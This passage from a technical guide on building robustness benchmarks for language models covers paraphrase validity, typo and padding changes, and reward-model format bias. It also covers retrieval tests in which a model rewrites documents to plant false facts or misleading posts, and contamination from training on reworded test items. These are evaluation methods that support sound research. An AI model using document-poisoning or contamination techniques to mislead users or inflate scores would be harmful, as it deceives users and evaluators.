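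When nearly all variants are sound, high agreement with a reviewer is weak evidence that a judge can catch faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants are faulty. A judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 95% of the time but catches none of the faults. A judge that catches 30 of the 50 and rejects no sound variants agrees 98% of the time, but 20 of the 970 variants it approves are still faulty. A builder needs to know the share of faulty variants that the judge catches. The simplest way to estimate this is to plant some faulty variants, such as paraphrases that leave out an exception in the original question.

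Romanou and colleagues did include bad examples when they checked their paraphrases, but only to show annotators what low scores meant on a five-point quality scale. About 98% of the ratings for GPT-4o's paraphrases were 4 or 5. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it rated its own paraphrases, and its score matched the rounded human average 83% of the time. A quality scale is also poorly suited to catching errors like the one in the careless returns paraphrase, which is fluent and mostly accurate and might well earn a 4.

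### Drops in Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* applies 15 changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The changes are of four kinds: word-level changes, padding (characters added before and after the prompt), added context such as a persona or an emotional plea, and paraphrase. The table shows the drop in average accuracy, in percentage points, for some of these changes. A negative figure is an improvement.

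| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy on the originals* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* | *66.4%* |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Dropped stop words | 4.6 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Random runs of spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Split words | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Line breaks around the prompt | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Added persona | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
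| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

All three models are at least a generation old, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it would probably do better in normal use. Its score drops are also oddly uniform. Padding barely affected it, but ten of the other twelve changes, from spaces around punctuation to a full paraphrase, each lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. The pattern could reflect real sensitivity to the changes or some difference between the run on the original questions and the later runs. Repeating the run on the original questions would help show which explanation is right.

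The typo results depend heavily on how many typos are added. The default setting gives a 50% probability of a typo per word and per character, and few users mistype half their words. This may explain an apparent conflict with *FLUKE*, where fluent changes did more damage than misspellings, because a spelling edit there only adds, drops or swaps a letter. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos on two smaller models, accuracy mostly declined as the number rose. A builder therefore learns more by testing several typo rates, including one taken from real messages.

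Combining changes can lower accuracy much more than making a single change. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the effect of a pair depended on which change came first. A builder who combines changes should therefore also report the effect of each one separately.

Some of the largest drops may have little to do with understanding the question. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original questions and 10.7% when the prompt was put in quotation marks. Guessing would score 20–25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. The way a program reads answers can matter more than any rewording. Romanou and colleagues describe one method that compares the probabilities of the answer options and another that extracts a marked answer from a written response. In their two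 sets of results for the open models, Qwen3-32B scores 54.8% and 81.5% on the original questions, most likely because of this difference in method.

On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level changes lowered Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the damaged words from the prompt into their code, which then wouldn't run, as in `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. A split word that is harmless in a history question can make a programming task almost impossible to pass, so a change that preserves the label in one benchmark has to be checked again before it is used in another.

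Step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. In a separate test with three of the word-level changes, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points when it answered directly and 2.4 when it reasoned first.

### Share of variance

Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They score each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

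The first part is the variance across questions of each question's average score over all its wordings. It reflects differences in difficulty. The second part is how much the score on one question varies from wording to wording.

Suppose a model answers three questions in four wordings each. It gets the first right every time, the second twice and the third never. Half of the twelve answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The question averages are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.167. Only the second question's results vary with wording. Their variance is 0.25 and the other two questions have none, so the average over the three questions is 0.083. Wording therefore accounts for a third of the total variance.

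In *Brittlebench*, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. A model can have a large share and only a small drop in its average score, because answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right both raise the variance but cancel out in the average. A share of half therefore doesn't mean that wording determines half of a model's score. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the share also depends on the choice of wording changes, since harsher ones would raise it. They ran each variant only once, so any randomness in a model's responses counts as sensitivity to wording, and they treat their figures as an upper bound.

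### Stable rankings and frequent changes of order

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, then tested 34 models, the newest from 2024. On average, a model's answer changed at least once across the original and its five paraphrases for 15–30% of the questions.

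To compare scores, they assembled 1,000 versions of each test by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original than on the reworded versions, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The counts don't show how large the differences were. About 14,000 of the MMLU questions came from its test set. If wording affected the result on a fifth of them, a model's scores on the 1,000 versions would have a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points, so a model that lost only a few tenths of a point from rewording would still score higher on the original than on the reworded versions.

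The order of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in the opposite order. The value was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

*Brittlebench* seems to contradict this, because a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. But that figure counts any change in the order of the six. In *perturber*, a paper about a software catalogue of text changes, Tran (2026) wrongly describes it as how often two given models swapped places.

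Most of the contradiction disappears once both results are expressed in pairs. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, and a τ of 0.9 means that about 28 of them, or 5%, change order. Six models form only 15 pairs. If each had an independent 5% chance of reversing, at least one would reverse 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵). This calculation is rough because pairs are not independent, but it shows that similar data can look stable when measured by τ and unstable when judged by whether any pair reverses.

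The studies also differ in ways that would make Lunardi and colleagues' ranking steadier. Their models range from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and rewording won't reverse a gap that wide. Six of the models have almost identical scores on every benchmark, close to the score from always choosing the same option. Lunardi and colleagues also ranked models by their median score over 1,000 mixtures of wordings, which averages out the effect of any one wording. *Brittlebench* ranked models after each change separately, and the changes that altered the ranking most were not paraphrases. With no worked examples in the prompt, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.84–0.89 for the three plain kinds of paraphrase, but only 0.63 for line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks. Someone choosing between two models with similar scores should therefore compare them on several wordings.

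Faulty paraphrases could also produce this pattern of lower scores and stable rankings, because almost every good model loses a point when a label is wrong. Lunardi and colleagues leave manual checks to future work. As evidence that the paraphrases preserve meaning, they note that models give more distinct answers as they see more wordings. But that number cannot fall as wordings are added, even if the wordings are faulty. The paraphrasing prompt also told GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments naturally. HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, consists of unfinished passages with four possible endings, so a paraphrase might have added its own ending and left no correct option.

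Their results also show why a builder should not score models on agreement between answers alone. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that gave the same answer more often tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the correlation was strongly positive (0.79). A model that always picks option 2 would agree with itself every time, even when it is wrong. Builders can avoid this problem by counting a model as consistent only when it answers every version of a question correctly.

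(Lunardi and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks suffer more from rewording because models have memorised them, but the correlation was not significant with only six benchmarks.)

### Changes that suit the task

The damage from a given change varies a lot with the task. The table shows the average percentage of items on which models in *FLUKE* went from right to wrong or vice versa. For named entities, where a model must find and classify the names in a sentence, the table shows the average change in an item's score.

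| Change | Pronouns | Named entities | School arithmetic | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalization | 7.6 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive | 26.2 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Negation | 24.4 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Unfamiliar names and places | 8.2 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 10.8 |

A benchmark builder working from the arithmetic results alone might leave out the passive voice, the most damaging of these changes for pronouns. A small trial with every family of changes is therefore worth running before choosing a few for the full benchmark. The entities were usually easier for models to identify after the switch to unfamiliar names, so 25.8 measures instability rather than lost accuracy.

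Because GPT-4o both made the edits and took the test, Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether it was more robust to the changes it was better at making. They compared the share of its edits that annotators accepted with its robustness to the same kind of change, and found no clear relation. For example, it wrote convincing Singapore English but often failed on items in that dialect, while it was poor at forming compound words but they rarely hurt its performance.

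Otmakhova and colleagues report acceptance rates for only 14 kinds of change, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate relation. It also doesn't directly test whether sentences a model wrote are easier for it to process. Comparing models gives more direct evidence, and Claude 3.5 was less affected than GPT-4o on all four tasks in the table, so any advantage GPT-4o had from writing the edits was too small to put it ahead. It is still safest to use an editor that isn't one of the models being tested.

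Warning a model doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 that the text had been altered and how, and saw no consistent improvement.

### Rewording for reward models

Reward models score other models' responses. Developers use them to train language models, so a reward model's preference for some irrelevant feature can end up in the trained model. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to items from RewardBench. Each item contains a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better than the other, and a reward model gets the item right if it gives the better response the higher score.

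Checking the order of two responses, rather than their scores, avoids having to decide what score each should get after a change. Putting quotation marks around a response leaves its content intact but makes it look worse, so a slightly lower score may be justified. When both responses have quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

The changes come in three groups. Controlled changes use fixed templates, such as ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Naturalistic ones include paraphrases, typos and conversion to speech and back. The rest are each specific to one subject. In the mathematics items, for example, the better response always had its final answer in a box and the worse one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of one leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had relied partly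 on the format. Paraphrasing the questions would not have revealed this, because the clue was in the format of the original benchmark's answers.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, and compared it with one trained in the standard way:

| Subject | Standard: original → changed | Trained on paraphrases: original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
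| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases also reduced the drop from other kinds of change, from 15.9 to 8.3 points on chat items. But the model did worse on the original items in every subject. On safety it also did worse on the changed items (73.1% against 75.3%), even though its drop was smaller, so ranking models by the drop alone would have put it first there.

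Wu and colleagues say that the naturalistic changes may not preserve meaning perfectly. For three of them, including deleting a random word, they required a similarity score of at least 0.7 between the old and new text. This is a weak safeguard because deleting a single "not" or "except" may hardly lower the score. Some of the measured drop may therefore come from pairs whose order was no longer clear.

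### Comparing results between studies

The same name can mean very different changes. In *FLUKE*, a typo is an added, missing or swapped letter. In *reWordBench*, it can be a pair of swapped letters in half of the words or one wrong character in 30% of them. In *Brittlebench*, the default probability of a typo is 50% per word and per character. Padding with quotation marks means adding five on each side in *Brittlebench* and ten in *reWordBench*. If scores drop four points in one study and eight in another, the difference may therefore come from the settings rather than the models. Tran attributes these inconsistencies to each research team writing its own code for the changes.

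*perturber*, a free software library, is meant to fix that. It has 68 changes in 11 families, each with a fixed name, definition and settings. Each call applies one change to a text, and users can chain calls to apply several. Most changes also take a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so two teams that use the same name, settings and seed get the same text. In Tran's tests, all 63 changes that don't call a language model gave identical output on every repeat. Sixteen rewrites, including the paraphrases, do call a language model and may come out differently each time, so teams that use them have to publish the rewritten text. The library can also run ten of the *Brittlebench* changes through the original code.

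A change can be in the catalogue and still be invalid. Tran had Llama 3.3 70B judge 313 pairs of original and changed text. It judged that the meaning stayed the same in every pair with changed formatting or padding, but in only 74% of pairs with word-level changes. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 passed 99.8% of word-level changes. The two catalogues differ, and the judges also answered different questions. Tran's judge compared meanings, while GPT-5 judged whether the original answer still held, which is what matters for a label.

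Tran's judge also made at least one doubtful decision in the other direction. It marked "What is the capital of France" and a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning, although a "why" question is unlikely to have "Paris" as its answer.

The catalogue also deliberately provides no standard selection or strength of changes, though it marks some as out of scope for robustness tests, such as those that hide instructions in invisible characters. Two teams using *perturber* could therefore pick different changes and publish average drops that can't be compared. To make a result comparable, a builder has to report the drop for each change separately, along with its settings, seed and software version, how the program reads answers, and the share of variants that people found faulty.

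## Rewriting the documents a model has to read

Many language models answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Those documents change over time, and some are wrong to begin with. To test how this affects a model's answers, a benchmark builder changes the document and keeps the question the same. The new document can be a real revision of a page, a real but misleading document, or a copy in which a language model has replaced a fact.

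### What the model should do with a changed document

The builder first has to decide what the model should do when a document disagrees with what it learned in training. It could follow the document, rely on its own knowledge, or report the conflict. This decision fixes the label. Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RbFT*, give the example of a page that places Pink Floyd's song "Time" on *Wish You Were Here*, when it is really on *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Compare that with a returns policy in which the builder has changed the return period from 30 days to 14:

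| Rule | Label for the return period | Label for the album |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the document | 14 days | *Wish You Were Here* |
| Rely on own knowledge | none, because only the shop can set the period | *The Dark Side of the Moon* |
| Report the conflict | 14 days, with no conflict to report | both albums, with a warning that the page looks wrong |

For the returns policy, only the first rule makes sense. For the album, all three are defensible, so the prompt has to specify which one applies. Tu and colleagues, who train models to cope with bad documents, always use the original answer as the label, but they prompt the model to answer "based on the given document". A test that did the same would penalize a model for following the prompt.

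In *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the correct reply to a question depends on whether the model can answer it correctly without documents. If it can, it must keep giving that answer whatever documents it receives. If it can't, it must give the right answer when the documents contain it, and otherwise reply "no such info". These rules are a sensible description of a good assistant, but two models can give the same reply to the same item and get different marks. A lucky guess without documents also changes which replies count as correct when the model is later given documents.

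### Real revisions

Many reading tests take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every past version of its articles. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) collected the edit history of each article behind a benchmark and compared every version with the one before it. When an editor had modified a paragraph, they stored its old and new versions if both had more than 500 characters. Where a benchmark passage matched the older version, they replaced it with the newer one and left the question and label unchanged. They kept a passage only if every accepted answer to at least one of its questions still appeared in the new text.

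Wu and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks and tested 42 models. Sixteen were encoders, an older type of model (BERT and its relatives) that marks a phrase in the passage instead of writing a reply. They tested the encoders on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Version 2.0 of SQuAD includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage.

The encoders' F1 scores hardly changed. The largest relative drop was 1.0% on version 1.1 and 1.52% on version 2.0. On the answerable questions in version 2.0 alone, it reached 3.06%. All 16 encoders lost accuracy on those questions, while ten improved on the unanswerable ones, so the overall average hides part of the effect. Perhaps the revised passages made the models slightly more likely to call any question unanswerable, which would lower one score and raise the other. Seven large language models were about as steady on the full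 SQuAD sets. Their scores changed by less than 1.3%, except that Falcon-7B lost 5.4% on version 2.0.

To find out which edits cause failures, Wu and colleagues took 384 cases from version 2.0 that at least one encoder got right before the revision and wrong after it. They compared these with 384 cases that every encoder got right both times. The kind of edit made little difference, and the size of the edit had almost no correlation with failure. Where the edit fell mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the cases that turned wrong, against 71.5% of those that stayed right. The odds of a failure were nearly five times as high when the edit changed that sentence.

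In one of their examples, an improvement to a page caused an error. A paragraph about graduates of the University of Chicago listed Jon Corzine, a former CEO of Goldman Sachs. An editor added more names, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of the bank. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had studied there, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B answered Corzine with the original paragraph and Winkelreid with the edited one.

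Two people then answered 210 of the questions where model answers had changed from right to wrong, using only the revised passage, and a third settled disagreements. They answered 86% correctly. The other 14% may be faulty items, though some may just be hard. Nobody answered the same questions from the original passages, so the two explanations can't be separated.

### Larger drops on selected and harder sets

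Wu and colleagues report much larger drops for language models elsewhere, but these need careful interpretation because the test items are adversarial. They built two "challenge" sets from SQuAD by keeping only questions on which at least one encoder failed after the change. For each pair of passages, they also treated as the original whichever version led to more failures. Real editors wrote every sentence in the resulting items.

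On the smaller of these sets, with 234 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, a net loss of 17 correct answers. If 14% of the items were faulty, as in the human check, that would be about 33 items, which could account for the entire loss. The human check used a different sample, so the fault rate here may differ, but a builder who selects items because models fail them should check every item.

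For seven other benchmarks, the researchers used the ordinary method without selecting for failure and tested 13 language models. They counted a model's response as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

| Benchmark | Average relative change |
|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −3.9% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several paragraphs) | −4.7% |
| TyDi QA (questions from people seeking information) | −8.6% |
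| Three sets that people wrote against live models | −11.0% to −12.7% |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic over a passage) | −22.2% |

Performance falls most on DROP, which also has the least reliable labels after a revision. If a question asks how many more points one team scored than another, and an editor corrects one of the scores, the right answer changes. The old answer may still appear in the passage, so the filter would keep the item with the wrong label. The human check covered only SQuAD 2.0, so a sample of DROP items needs the same check before anyone takes the 22% fall as evidence of poor reasoning.

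### Edits that leave the answer in place

The filter also removes many of the revisions that matter most. When a shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, "30 days" disappears from the page and the filter drops the item. The remaining edits are mostly rewording, added detail and changes elsewhere in the paragraph. A model could pass every one of these items and still give customers the old return period. The filter therefore selects milder edits, at least in the sense that few of them change the answer, which probably helps explain the small drops on SQuAD.

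Two neighbouring versions of a page usually differ only by what one editor did in one sitting, whereas a model trained two years ago may be given a page that dozens of people have since changed. A benchmark builder could compare versions a year apart, but fewer labels would still be correct.

The filter can also keep revisions that it should remove. If the shop's new page allows returns for 14 days but exchanges for 30, the phrase "30 days" still appears, and the item keeps a label that is now wrong. It is better to have people answer the question from the revised page and to record their answer as the new label. Revisions that change the answer are then useful in a contrast set.

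Wu and colleagues compared real revisions with synthetic changes only as training data, so they don't show whether synthetic changes to the test passages would have given the same results. They retrained encoders on passages with either real revisions or one of 13 automatic changes, such as random character swaps and deleted words, and tested them on the challenge sets. Both kinds of training generally helped. With real revisions, the relative drop for DeBERTa-large on the smaller set shrank from 15.2% to 11.2%, and in some cases synthetic changes helped even more. The two kinds of change therefore seem to expose some of the same weaknesses. But changes that are useful for training may still make a poor test. To find out whether synthetic scores predict natural ones, researchers would need to run the same models on both versions of the same passages.

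### Real documents that mislead

Editors usually revise a page to improve it, but people also write things that are one-sided or false, and a search program may find those too. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built the RAGuard benchmark from such material in *Worse than Zero-shot?*. They took 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, and reduced its verdicts to "true" or "false" to use as labels. GPT-4 wrote search terms for each claim, and a web search limited to the discussion site Reddit returned up to ten posts. The finished collection has 16,331 documents.

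GPT-4 then judged each claim with a single post as context, and its response determined the post's class:

| Class | GPT-4's response with that post | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | correct verdict | 16.4% |
| Misleading | wrong verdict | 11.1% |
| Unrelated | post has no bearing on the claim | 72.5% |

This definition of "misleading" depends on a model's behaviour rather than on the post itself, so it is easy to measure and suits a test of models. However, it can count a post as misleading even if the post had no influence on the model's answer. GPT-4o, a related model, judged only 67.3% of the claims correctly with no documents, so GPT-4 would probably have got many of them wrong without the posts. A stricter definition would require the model to be right without the post and wrong with it.

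Zeng and colleagues tested eight models, and every prompt warned that the context might be unrelated or incorrect. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | No documents | One search result | Five search results | Misleading posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
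| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 59.1% | 58.9% | 26.9% |

All eight models did best with no documents. With only misleading posts, they all fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. The average relative drop was 43.5%. The paper gives 46.5%, which matches the average without OLMo-1B, the smallest model. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

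The last column probably overstates the harm. Only about 30% of the claims have a misleading post, while the first column appears to cover all of them. Claims that attract misleading posts may be harder to judge, so the fair baseline is accuracy on those same claims without documents. The scoring also counts any reply outside the permitted options as wrong, so a model that declined to base a verdict on one Reddit post would count as misled.

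The search results are closer to ordinary use. At least one misleading post turned up for 21.3% of claims when the search returned one document and for 44.8% when it returned five. With one search result, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.8 points, depending on the model. These figures still don't estimate the effect on real systems, which would also find news reports and official statistics.

GPT-4o had a smaller relative drop in accuracy than any other model except OLMo-1B, which was already close to chance. This was despite a possible disadvantage for GPT-4o, since GPT-4's errors defined the misleading posts. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash reclassified some of the posts, their agreement with GPT-4 on supporting and misleading posts was 0.79 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classes therefore don't depend entirely on how one model classifies posts.

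Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 items to four people. The posts improved the accuracy of the two with little political knowledge and barely changed that of the two experts. This suggests the posts contain clues a careful reader can use, such as a mismatch between the year in the claim and the year in the post. Four people are too few to establish how large the gap between people and models is.

Human judgments can also define the classes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) uses health documents that expert assessors had already labelled helpful, harmful or neutral. It also tests documents that language models wrote to mislead, for instance by inverting a claim in a helpful document. These adversarial documents substantially lowered agreement with the medical evidence, but models could stay accurate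 when helpful documents were also present. A benchmark that supplies only bad documents would miss this, and it would test a much rarer situation than having one bad source among several good ones.

### Replacing a fact

A builder who wants to control exactly what is false can have a language model plant the error. Tu and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. Give the model the question, the right answer and the documents, and ask for a misleading wrong answer of the same type (a person for a person, a date for a date).
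2. Give the model each document in turn, and ask it to rewrite the text so that everything related to the right answer refers to the wrong one, in a similar style.

They used 3,000 questions from three benchmarks, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the original label.

| Documents | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 20.8 |
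| Five original passages | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| About 40% with the false fact | 32.8 | 30.4 |
| All five with the false fact | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| All five on the topic but unhelpful | 16.9 | 15.9 |
| All five irrelevant | 7.1 | 12.4 |

Both models did much worse with the false fact in every passage than with no documents. Llama did even worse with five irrelevant passages, which contained no false answer to repeat, so much of its loss may come from looking for the answer in the documents instead of using what it learned in training. To separate this from the effect of the false fact itself, a builder should include irrelevant documents as a control and count how often the model gives the planted answer rather than another wrong one.

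Another objection is that a false fact can end up testing whether the model already knows the true one. In the RAGuard paper, Zeng and colleagues point to a dataset that changes the worldwide earnings of the film *Titanic*. Nothing in the edited text reveals the change, so it would probably fool a person too, whereas a real misleading post often contains clues that something is wrong. This objection doesn't apply to a returns policy, because the model is supposed to follow the new figure.

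### One missed mention

The rewriting step has to find every trace of the old fact. Suppose the returns policy is a longer page, and the builder wants to shorten the return period from 30 days to 14. The test needs a customer whose answer depends on the period, unlike the original customer, who bought a sale item and can't return it under either one. Suppose this new customer ordered a full-price jacket, received it a few days later, on 3 February, and asks on 23 February whether he can return it. The rewrite should change the label from "yes" to "no".

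| Original policy | Correct version for 14 days |
|---|---|
| Orders placed before 1 March may be returned within 30 days, except sale items. | … within 14 days, except sale items. |
| The 30 days begin on the day of delivery. | The 14 days begin on the day of delivery. |
| For example, you can return a jacket delivered on 3 February until 5 March. | … until 17 February. |
| We pay refunds within 30 days of receiving your parcel. | (no change) |

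A program that replaces every "30 days" and "30" with the new number gets two of the four sentences wrong. It changes the refund deadline, which is a separate fact, and misses the example, because "5 March" doesn't contain the number 30. The page then gives a 14-day limit and, two sentences later, allows a return after 30 days. The customer is too late under the stated limit but has ten days left under the example. A model that answers "yes" has some support in the text, and one that points out the contradiction gives the most helpful reply, but both count as wrong because the label is "no".

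A language model would probably handle this page better than search and replace, but it has many chances to miss a mention in a long document. If it caught each mention independently 95% of the time, about 40% of documents with ten mentions would contain at least one old value (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tu and colleagues use a small model, with three billion parameters, to make the rewrites, and their procedure has no step for checking them. This matters less for training data, their main purpose, than it would for a benchmark.

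Several checks take little effort. Before editing, the builder can list every mention of the old value, along with any dates and sums that follow from it. After the edit, the builder can have a model answer the question from each paragraph separately, and recheck any paragraph that still yields the old answer. A person who hasn't seen the original should then read the whole page for contradictions. The builder can relabel documents that fail and use them to test whether a model reports a conflict, provided the prompt asks it to.

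### Removing the answer

*RARE*, which contains no false facts, uses questions generated from company filings, economic surveys and housing reports. It changes the passage containing the answer in two ways. One deletes the words or sentence that contain the answer. The other translates the passage into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the answer. The benchmark also gives models the top three results from each of three real search models.

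Deletion can also miss a mention. If a company's revenue appears in both a sentence and a table, deleting only the sentence leaves the answer available, so the label "no such info" is wrong.

The overall score is the average over every combination of question version and document version. Let *Q* be the set of question versions, *D* the set of document versions, both including the originals, and *f* equal 1 if the model responds as the rule requires and 0 otherwise. Then

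overall robustness = (1 / (|*Q*| × |*D*|)) × the sum of *f* over all pairs.

Three narrower scores vary only the question, only the document, or only the search results:

| Model | Overall | Changed questions | Changed documents | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.542 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.542 | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
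| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.498 | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |

Seven of the nine models tested did worst with changed documents, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini did worse with search results. Zeng and colleagues nonetheless conclude that changed documents are consistently the weakest point.

These scores don't measure whether a model's correct answers stay correct when the items change. A model that fails both the original item and every variant gets zero, the same score as a model that fails only the variants. Reporting accuracy on the unchanged items as well would distinguish the two.

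The prompt also conflicts with the scoring rule. The prompt instructs the model to answer strictly from the context, and one of its worked examples gives "no such info" when a related passage lacks the answer. But the scoring rule requires the model to give the answer anyway if it can do so without documents. Suppose a model reads perfectly, follows the prompt, and can answer a share *k* of the questions without documents. It passes on every back-translated passage but on only a share 1 − *k* of the passages with the answer deleted. If both kinds count equally, its document score is 1 − *k*/2, which falls as *k* rises. At *k* = 0.4 the score would be 0.8. Most of the questions concern specific figures from recent reports, so *k* is probably small, and the conflict is unlikely to explain scores as low as 0.36 to 0.51.

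The automatic grader is another possible source of error. When a reply's text doesn't match the label, the grader accepts it if a model of sentence meaning rates the two as at least 90% similar. Such a model can rate two different sums of money as very similar. For answers such as "14 days", comparing the numbers directly is safer.

### Realism and control

Real revisions contain the kinds of changes readers will meet, but one revision often includes several, making it hard to tell which caused a failure. They are also available only where someone has kept old versions. Real misleading posts are the most realistic test of judgment because their errors come with the tone, omissions and half-truths that people use. However, the builder cannot control their length, topic or style, and needs an outside authority, such as PolitiFact or a panel of medical assessors, to label them. Replacing a fact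 gives the builder almost complete control, since two documents can differ in a single value, but the value the builder chooses may have little to do with what changes or goes wrong in practice.

A benchmark can combine the realism of revisions with the control of replacement. For a returns benchmark, a builder could collect old and new versions of real shops' pages from a web archive and count how often the period, the exceptions and the proof of purchase changed. The builder would then make those changes one at a time, in the same proportions, to pages where the mentions of these details are already listed. A smaller set of unedited real revisions, labeled by people who read the new page, would show whether the models that do well on the controlled edits also do well on real ones.

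## Whether new versions of a test defeat memorised answers

The original item behind a reworded question or revised document may have been public for years, so a model may have memorised it. Builders often hope that a new version will also deal with contamination, because the model may not recognise it. When researchers tested this by deliberately training models on test items, most rewordings helped little, and the updates that did help also changed which questions an uncontaminated model got right.

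### Memory that looks like robustness or fragility

Suppose an uncontaminated model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in their original wording and 48 after a valid rewording, so its true drop is 12 points. A developer then trains it on the original questions, and it memorises the answers to 75 of them. The drop a tester now measures depends on whether the model can still recall those answers when the wording changes.

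| Model | Original | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Contaminated, recalls answers in any wording | 90% | 87% | 3 points |
| Contaminated, recalls answers only in the original wording | 90% | 48% | 42 points |

The calculation assumes the model has memorised the same share of easy and hard questions and solves the rest as it did before. The second model looks much more robust, and the third much more fragile, than it is.

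Models can carry memorised answers over from one wording of a question to another. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword test questions until a standard check for copied text no longer caught them. They then trained models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. For MMLU, they trained the models on the reworded questions 16 times, far more exposure than most accidental leaks would give.

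In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for unplanned leaks. They looked for "semantic duplicates", texts worded differently from a test item but close enough in substance that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site Codeforces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

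The definition is broad. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, a common exercise, so many of the duplicates are probably ordinary teaching material rather than leaked test items. They can still raise a score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions and discussions of a question may also stay in the data after a developer has removed every exact copy. A builder therefore can't assume that filtering the training data has removed all contamination.

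### Two measures of an update

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, contaminated models themselves, so that they could compare each model's answers before and after. They went through five steps:

1. Screen 14 open models with three methods for detecting contamination, and drop any model that one of the methods flagged. Ten models remained, with 3 to 34 billion parameters.
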